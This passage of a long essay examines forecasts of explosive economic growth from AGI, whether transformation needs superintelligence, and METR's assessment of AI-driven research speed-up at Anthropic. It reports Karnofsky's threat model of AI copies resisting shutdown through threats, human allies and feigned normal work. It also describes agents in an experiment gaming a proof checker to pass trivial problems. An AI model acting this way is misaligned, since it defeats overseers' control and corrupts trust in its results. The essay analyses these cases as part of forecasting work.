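The usual textbook model of growth gives a similar answer without any industrial detail. It treats output Y as the product of technology A, capital K and labor L:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents reflect the shares of income that go to capital and to labor. If AI can replace workers, doubling the combined number of AI systems and people doubles L. Output then rises by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)) before capital adjusts, and doubles once capital has doubled too.

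*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, applies this model to AI. Cunningham supposes that the world has 100 million AI systems as capable as people in about 2030, that all of them work in the United States, and that their number doubles every year. He treats this as a yearly doubling of the labor force (and mistakenly gives the immediate rise in output as a third), but the labor force would grow more slowly at first because the country already has about 165 million workers. In the first year the total rises from 265 to 365 million, and output grows by 24% even if capital stays fixed. In the next two years output grows by 34% and then 43%.

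Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers would have to be. They use a similar model with no technological progress at all, and let investment pay for both machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of adding one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. From hardware prices and the same central estimate for the brain as Binder's, they put the cost at about $15,000, so saving 20% is enough. Western countries have saved that much. But if the brain's work takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. At the recent pace of improvement in chips, that tenfold gap would close in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which Binder's includes.

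Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that more AI workers also produce more ideas, and their third concerns the one-time gain from automation. After considering the objections, they estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

### Tasks that machines can't do

All these calculations assume that AI can do every kind of work production needs. Many economists doubt this, or expect it to take a very long time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) showed why the last few tasks left to automate matter so much. In its model, production needs every task, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Output therefore depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links.

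If AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move to the remaining share f, output rises by at most a factor of

1 / f^(1/(1−σ))

This is the formula Tadepalli uses for research teams, and σ again measures how well tasks can substitute for one another.

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum rise, σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
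| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's reply to the objection corresponds to the bottom of the first column. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and that by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This requires people who lose other work to be able and willing to do those tasks, which would be difficult if, for example, truck drivers had to retrain as surgeons.

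The annual growth rate that a given rise implies depends on how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise within eight years means 33% a year, but over forty years it means only 6%. Aghion and colleagues considered a case in which, each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do. With σ at one half, output per person then grows at a steady 2% a year in the long run. After three centuries machines do 95% of all tasks, yet growth has not accelerated, because cheap automated goods make up a shrinking share of spending while the work that only people can do becomes more valuable.

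This is consistent with Binder. When the share left to people reaches zero, labor drops out of the equation and output becomes proportional to capital, as in the one-industry example. Growth can therefore stay ordinary while automation is nearly complete and become explosive once it is complete.

*The Great Inflection* is a debate from the spring of 2023 between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu about which of these to expect. They defined explosive growth as about 20% a year for at least a decade. Assuming AI comes to do most human work, Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy gave it 10–20%.

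Clancy's best evidence was that American economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the twentieth century, even as cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced assembly workers, and computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Companies could build as many of these machines as they liked and had a strong incentive to automate the remaining work. For growth to explode, he said, automation must either become much faster or reach every task.

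Besiroglu agreed with that condition but thought AI would meet it. Earlier machines each automated a narrow task, and companies had to reorganize around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can do would take over many tasks at once. Its computing power can also grow as fast as people invest in it, unlike the supply of engineers who designed earlier machines. He expected only a few decades between having enough computing power to automate a fifth of tasks and having enough to automate nine-tenths. Clancy's evidence is strong against AI that spreads one task at a time but has little bearing on AI that can do everything a person can, because no past technology could do that.

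*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that American businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT research which tasks companies automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

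Charles Jones, a co-author of both weak-link papers, accepts that AI may eventually do everything people do. His 2026 essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from the essay that AI will add little to growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with 13% growth by 2040, assumes automation comes too late. It expects at least 30% by then. The disagreement is mostly about when machines will do the last tasks.

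AI that people can't trust would have a similar effect to AI that lacks a skill, because if someone has to check every important decision, checking becomes a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third. Output then rises at most eightfold. That rise would still transform society, but they concede that the limit could well prevent explosive growth.

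### Slow adoption, regulation and scarce inputs

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and AGI might too. In Cunningham's model, however, slow adoption delays growth by only about four and a half years. The model assumes that AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, and that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate that would take twenty years to close half of a fixed gap. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and the gap has become so large that closing 3.5% of it each year has more than doubled actual output. Soon actual output is also doubling every year.

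The weakness of this answer is that it assumes the potential keeps doubling whether or not anyone uses the new AI systems. In practice, buyers of these systems pay for the next ones, so if companies were slow to adopt AI, there would be less money for chips and robots, and the potential would grow more slowly. Cunningham's calculation works best if a few early adopters can finance the expansion among themselves, as Binder's automated sector does.

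Automation could also be slow because some tasks are much harder for AI than others. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it took eighty years, since output would grow by only 12% a year. If it took 35 years, output would grow by 30% a year. They think thirty to forty years is about the longest the transition could take.

Governments could forbid much of this, but Binder argues that a ban in one country would send the factories and profits to another, because automated industry could operate almost anywhere. Countries would have a military incentive to allow it as well as a commercial one, since a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Erdil and Besiroglu add that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got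 machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Britain gave up the bans by the 1840s.

However, Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself, not to stop everyone from using it. Advanced AI also depends on huge data centers, which are easier to find than smuggled blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu recognize this, but think better software will make AI cheaper and so harder to control. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite serious efforts to control them.

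Materials look like a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Mining is about 1% of output, so it can become several times as expensive without slowing the economy much. Binder estimates that poorer ores would take only about two percentage points off a growth rate of 79%. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Output would still double about every year and a half with round-the-clock shifts and electricity from either nuclear plants or solar panels and batteries. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

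Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure that nothing else would run short. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after farming began, until population stopped keeping up. They treat this as one new bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration, which gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at particular inputs such as land, where people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable area.

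Waste heat would end this growth if energy use rose as fast as output. After ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, the heat would equal a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the surface by about 11°C. After five doublings, the warming would be only about 0.4°C. Output on Earth could therefore double every year for less than a decade before the heat caused serious harm, but that would still be long enough to transform the world economy.

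### Human service and the gap between output and GDP

Another objection is that people will always want some things from other people. They may prefer a human babysitter or singer even if a machine is just as good. Cunningham doubts that such preferences are strong, since for two centuries people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogs and recordings. Binder accepts that people may have this preference but says it doesn't affect his result, because robots could still build factories even if human babysitters charged more every year.

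One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all this output, and whether anyone wants a new car every other day. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for over three doublings. Further growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race or building in space. But even the tenfold rise would be comparable to the thirteenfold rise in output per person since 1820.

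Explosive growth in physical output need not produce explosive growth in GDP. When statisticians calculate GDP growth, they weight each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of manufactured goods doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%. If manufactured goods make up 20% of spending, GDP grows by about 22%. If they have become so cheap that they make up only 2%, GDP grows by about 4%. Binder does not try to convert his result into GDP, because the prices needed for the conversion would themselves change so much.

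The gap would probably be small at first. GDP includes investment in factories and robots, so a boom that mostly builds more factories would show up in the statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu also think it unlikely that competent agencies would miss growth of 30% a year. They cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have added just 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. The gap would widen once most people had all the goods they wanted.

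Some of the largest effects wouldn't depend on GDP. A small country with automated factories could produce more weapons than a populous one without them. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their governments. Binder fears that full automation would end this dependence and make every country like those whose rulers live off oil revenue and ignore the public. Such a change would be a singularity in the broad sense even if incomes rose slowly.

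### Why economists expect 3.5% growth

Most economists expect nothing like this, even when asked to assume very capable AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records (superforecasters) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast the American economy first based on their own expectations, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

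In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It does years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal. Robots can do all the tasks in an autonomous factory, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045–2049.

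| Group | On their own expectations | If AI progress is rapid | Range for rapid progress (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and that the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth.

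The forecasters most often explained their growth forecasts by noting that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, shortages of energy and chips, and the chance that unrest or many people leaving work would reduce output. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the economy would double every year, but it's harder to see how they would hold growth to 3.5% two decades after such AI exists.

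The economists expect rapid progress to make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. By the weak-link formula, AI could produce that gain by taking over roughly a fifth of all tasks, even in the least favorable case, where σ is zero. The share rises to about a quarter after allowing for the extra people who leave work, and somewhat higher because the economists' ordinary forecast already includes some AI. But in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, so the forecast implies that much of what AI could do would remain undone twenty years later.

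Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. AI that surpasses people at most tasks may also still be unable to do some others, and in weak-link models that gap can determine whether growth explodes. Cunningham, who finds the scenario close to AGI, considers another explanation, that AI might raise or lower GDP and the median obscures both possibilities. He rejects it because even the pessimistic forecasts appear to be higher with rapid progress than without it.

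The sample is also small. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region hardly changed the results.

Binder's series argues that forecasting slow growth implicitly means forecasting that full automation won't happen. A survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that many economists would disagree. The experts surveyed disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected it at different times.

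## Thought experiments: whether such a change would need or bring superintelligence

Binder's automated economy needs a huge number of machines about as capable as a person, but none that are smarter. Some people would say that such a workforce is already a superintelligence, and others think it would soon build one. If the workforce counts as a superintelligence, a transformed society needs superintelligence almost by definition. If the workforce only builds one, superintelligence is a result of the change and not a requirement, just as the Industrial Revolution led to aircraft but did not need them.

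### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

By 2014 he had a broader view. His book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarizes:

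- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

Today's companies don't qualify as collective superintelligences. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, such a group has to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A larger and better-organized group might meet that standard.

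A hundred million tireless copies of one skilled worker, none smarter than the original, would work as many hours each year as about 440 million people with full-time jobs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) offer a standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need at most about a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that means matching 300,000 years of work within one year. The copies could put in that much working time in about six hours.

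A large number of human-level AIs would clearly have enough labor for such a change, but they may not be able to divide the work among themselves. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only slightly sooner than one.

The history of science offers some evidence that adding researchers does little to speed up discovery. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the extra scientists seemed to add nothing. But such lists may stay about the same length however much people discover, because readers can remember only so many names. Another commenter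 asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. It seems very doubtful that it would.

AI copies could share what they learn far more easily than scientists do. But human groups also benefit from having members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical systems can gain this way.

Whether the hundred million copies are a superintelligence therefore depends on how they are organized, though they could transform society either way. If each one keeps the accounts of a different company, they are just a workforce. If they can work together to design a fusion reactor better and faster than any human organization could, and can do the same with almost any other problem, they are a collective superintelligence.

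### Human-level minds in very large numbers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how leading AI developers picture the future, asks what would happen if machines could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Collecting about 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide roughly a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 of these machines for each person. Valued at $100 an hour in today's wages, one machine working around the clock would do nearly $900,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth.

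The dollar figure is a measure of how much labor this is, but nobody would earn that much, because wages would collapse long before then. Supplying the energy would require solar panels covering an area larger than all the world's land, assuming they turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

But the argument works with much smaller numbers. A thousandth of that power, 1,000 watts per person, is less than half of what the average person uses now, and it would still run 50 minds per person. With 1,000 watts per person, even Nvidia's H100 chips could run more minds than there are people, if one chip can match a brain. The main obstacle would be making nearly 12 billion chips, which at their 2023 price would cost about three times what the world produces in a year.

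Shulman uses the same comparison to explain why computers haven't already transformed the economy. Adding ten million H100s a year to a world with eight billion brains raises total computation by only about 0.1%. Earlier computers added far less and could do only a few kinds of work. He estimates that each doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that to rise to a full doubling or more once AI can replace people across the economy.

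None of this requires a mind better than the best human ones. Shulman accepts that extra intelligence may bring little benefit in some fields. Because weather is chaotic, an economy a trillion times larger might extend forecasts by only a week or so. But it could build a million times as many machines by repeating what people already know how to do.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could overthrow humanity by their numbers if none of them were smarter than a person. He assumes that they work together to do so, for whatever reason. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could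 earn money to buy more computers.

Karnofsky argues that the AI copies could resist being switched off by recruiting or threatening human allies, who would rent servers for them, or by pretending to work normally for the companies that run them. He compares them to an enormous population of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. We would be right to worry if those people wanted to bring down civilization.

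If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be only a few million at first. The assumption that they all cooperate matters even more. Karnofsky says that having many rival AI systems wouldn't protect us if they sided with one another, but he leaves the hard question of whether they would for later essays. Still, if he is right about what they could do together, human-level AI could end human control of the world. That would be terrible, but it would still be a singularity in the broad sense.

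### What limits a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines something more capable in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed and can spend weeks on a task without supervision. They have no bodies but can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

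This country is well beyond human-level AI, though people often cite it as an example of it. It would be a speed superintelligence, quite possibly a collective one, and perhaps a quality one too. So predictions about what it could achieve are weak evidence about what copies of an ordinary professional could achieve.

Amodei's account of its limits is more useful here. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he thinks intelligence can likewise run short of the things it needs:

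- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Chaotic systems stay hard to predict, as Ord also noted.
- Laws and habits slow things down. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people may not want to change how they live.
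- Physical laws are absolute.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Amodei thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells. He also thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best evidence is that some of them could have been made earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

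These limits also reduce the advantage of superintelligence over human-level AI. If a drug trial takes three years whoever designs it, a superintelligence can't finish one sooner than a team of good human-level researchers, though it might choose a better drug to test and so need fewer trials. The more the outside world slows progress, the more of the achievable change human-level AI could bring about without superintelligence.

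### Whether human-level AI would be a brief stage

Many people who accept all this think it hardly matters, because AI would not stay at human level for long. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor without human help.

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI even if nobody improved the software. Processor speeds were doubling every 18 months, so a machine that thought as fast as a person would think ten times as fast five years later. This argument is weaker now because individual processors have sped up much more slowly since then. Most of the gains have come from running many processors in parallel, which makes it easier to run more copies of an AI than to run faster ones. His other reasons have held up better. Besides Good's feedback loop, he pointed out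 that once one AI system has mastered a skill, others can copy it without repeating the training. He also saw no natural stopping point, since each improvement would be profitable.

In the strongest version of the argument, the only plausible futures are that AI progress stops before AGI or that superintelligence makes the world unrecognizable. On this view, it is a mistake to expect AGI to make cell-grown meat cheap while farm lobbies keep it illegal, because AGI would also be better than people at lobbying, law and politics. Yet people who argue this way also say that if AI somehow stopped at the level of a very able person, nearly everyone would lose their job and the political order would not survive. So they expect superintelligence to follow AGI, but concede that a transformation doesn't need it.

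Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. They use "AGI" to mean a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks.

| Route | How it could work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power and data, and train larger models | How much ability each increase brings |
| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building AI | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
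| Groups of agents | AGI systems form companies or markets that can do what no member could | How abilities emerge in large groups |
| Recursive improvement | AI designs better AI, or produces better training data for it | Whether the feedback explodes or fizzles out |

They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give about 11-fold growth. Another decade at tenfold a year would make it possible to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one that can run today. Even if no single system ever got past human level, they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster copies would not be a superintelligence. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human level, at least if collectives count.

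They also list seven obstacles: a shortage of good training data, the money and resources required, the limits of neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, an "abstraction barrier", the problem of evaluating superhuman work, and deliberate restraint. They don't know which would stop progress and which would only slow it.

The abstraction barrier is the most likely of the seven to leave individual systems near human level. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. AI has proved major theorems, but Genewein and colleagues regard most of its achievements, including new proofs, as discoveries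 within concepts that people supplied.

Difficulty evaluating work could also hold back groups. In one experiment, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected and organized a boycott, but could not stop the others. A very large group could fail in the same way if nobody could tell good work from bad.

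People might also decide to stop developing AI at around human level. Bostrom thought that serious political opposition could arise then, as machines began to threaten human supremacy, though he doubted that it would succeed. Stopping there would be hard but conceivable, because a country could gain most of the economic benefits of AGI while forbidding anything smarter.

The length of the stage between AGI and superintelligence matters more than whether it ends. In Binder's model, the slowest important industries take about four years to double for the first time. If superintelligence followed AGI within six months, it would arrive before the factories had changed much and would probably direct the rest of the transformation. If superintelligence took ten years to arrive, human-level AI would already have remade the economy.

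### Molecular nanotechnology

Many accounts of superintelligence depend on technology that seems like magic, and molecular nanotechnology is a good test case. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. Molecular machines would build objects by placing each atom or small group of atoms precisely, and they could also copy themselves. An AI with such machines could replace or destroy the world's industry without waiting for anyone to build factories.

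*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, quotes a typical forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. But the forecast also depends on a shortage of brilliant workers being the main thing holding such technologies back, and hardly anyone has checked whether it is.

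Chemists have long doubted that a machine could place individual atoms. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected in 2001 that the tiny fingers it would need would themselves be made of atoms, and so would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs don't need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to order.

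A later dispute concerns how much an AI could work out without a laboratory. One skeptic, who runs a company that is trying to build these machines, points out that the designs depend on van der Waals forces, weak attractions between molecules that aren't bonded to each other. The basic form of the standard practical simulation method handles these forces badly. Chemists can add corrections, but they have tested them mainly on familiar materials. More accurate methods quickly come to require too much computation as the number of atoms rises. According to the skeptic, two leading researchers in the field simulated a set of reactions for building with diamond and later found that some of them went differently in the laboratory.

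A defender of the idea answered with a thought experiment in which ten thousand of the smartest scientists and engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think. They can do almost no new experiments, and their simulations can use only 10^30 operations in total, which would take one H100 GPU some 30 million years. The defender put their chance of designing working nanotechnology at perhaps 40%, while the skeptic put it at zero and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

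The comparison goes too far, since chemists have published a great deal about how atoms behave and nothing about those fingers. But the skeptic has a good point about error. Some published results are wrong, and many models could fit the rest. Without experiments, even a brilliant mind couldn't tell which was right. A real superintelligence could probably get access to a laboratory, so the forecast depends largely on how many experiments it would need and how long each would take.

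Epoch AI wants engineers to study such questions. They would define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and then estimate the time or resources that developing the technology would take. For nanotechnology, the time might depend mostly on the longest series of experiments that must be done one after another. If that series had 500 experiments and each took a week, the work would take nearly ten years, even if the AI did all its thinking instantly. If each took a day, it would take about 16 months. These numbers are invented, but a good study could replace them with estimates.

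Such studies have been right before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. It knows of only one public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Binder estimates that robots could double a simple solar power system in weeks.

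The studies also don't have to predict how a superintelligence thinks. If a billion AI systems as good as the top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, the study would at least show what the smarter ones would have to do better. Until someone does this work, a forecast of nanotechnology within two years is a guess. Shulman's and Binder's forecasts don't depend on that forecast.

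### Four cases

Superintelligence and social transformation can happen together or separately. In these four cases, superintelligence means a single system that is qualitatively far smarter than any human mind.

- Both: AI research speeds itself up, and within a few years machines far smarter than people have redesigned most of the economy.
- Superintelligence only: a government builds such a machine and allows it to answer questions only in pure mathematics. Everyone else goes to work as before.
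- Transformation only: a treaty or a technical barrier keeps AI at the level of good professionals. Billions of copies, many of them operating robots, do nearly all paid work.
- Neither: AI matters about as much as the internet did, and people still do most of the work.

| Case | Singularity in the broad sense | Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good) | Transformative AGI |
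|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes, if computing keeps doubling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence only | No | No | Only in part: superhuman minds exist, but no "new reality" rules | Yes, if AI rapidly improving AI produced it | No |
| Transformation only | Yes | Yes, if computing keeps doubling | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the four requires a finite-time singularity. If collective superintelligence counts as superintelligence, the "transformation only" case becomes much rarer, because billions of copies could probably organize themselves into a collective superintelligence. The case could still occur if the copies remained separate workers or coordinated no better than people do.

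"Superintelligence only" would be hard to maintain, since the machine's owners could make a fortune by using it for something other than mathematics. "Transformation only" might also be unstable, as the no-middle-ground argument implies. If the treaty collapsed in its second year, superintelligence might arrive before society had changed much. If it held for thirty years, a generation would grow up in a world where people's work was no longer needed, even though no machine was smarter than the smartest people.

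## Observation: the pace of AI research and AI's effects on the economy

In December 2026 the world is closest to the last of those four cases. People still do most of the work, and no machine is better than the best people at everything. Whether this lasts depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of what AI can do turns into things people use. Researchers have begun to measure both.

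### Anthropic at twice its old pace

The most detailed evidence on AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, the group that measures time horizons, had staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not test them itself.

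METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

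The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The measured change in pace therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, a problem that chess ratings also have.

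The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. At present, AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

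Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also removed. Readers can examine the index themselves, but they have to take the 80% figure, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, largely on trust.

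### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as two years' worth of progress in one year, judged by the pace expected without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

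In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed that threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking they had not.

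On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

It makes sense for a safety rule to allow forecasts, because a benchmark trend reveals a speed-up only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had recognized a significant past acceleration only afterward. But the filing doesn't specify the future models, the size of the expected speed-up, or a date. It is a company's prediction about itself, and it adds little to METR's estimate as evidence that an explosion has begun.

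### A jump, a faster pace or an acceleration

Suppose Anthropic's models made exactly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, between October 2025 and October 2026. At least three histories would fit that measurement, and they lead to very different futures. The table gives each year's progress, in years at the old pace.

| What happened | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
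| A one-time jump, then the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A lasting, constant speed-up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A pace that keeps rising exponentially | 2 | 7 | 25 |

In the last row, the pace starts at its old level and reaches 3.5 times that level after a year. This gives 0.7 years of progress in the first six months and 1.3 in the next six, whereas a constant speed-up would give 1 in each. An index that can only place the whole year's pace between 1.5 and 2.8 is too coarse to show the difference. Even the well-informed observer that Li and colleagues imagined often needed most of the available time to recognize an acceleration.

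The scores of unreleased models are some evidence against the one-time jump. They continue along the steeper line, which makes a single step up much harder to argue for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one happened when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models.

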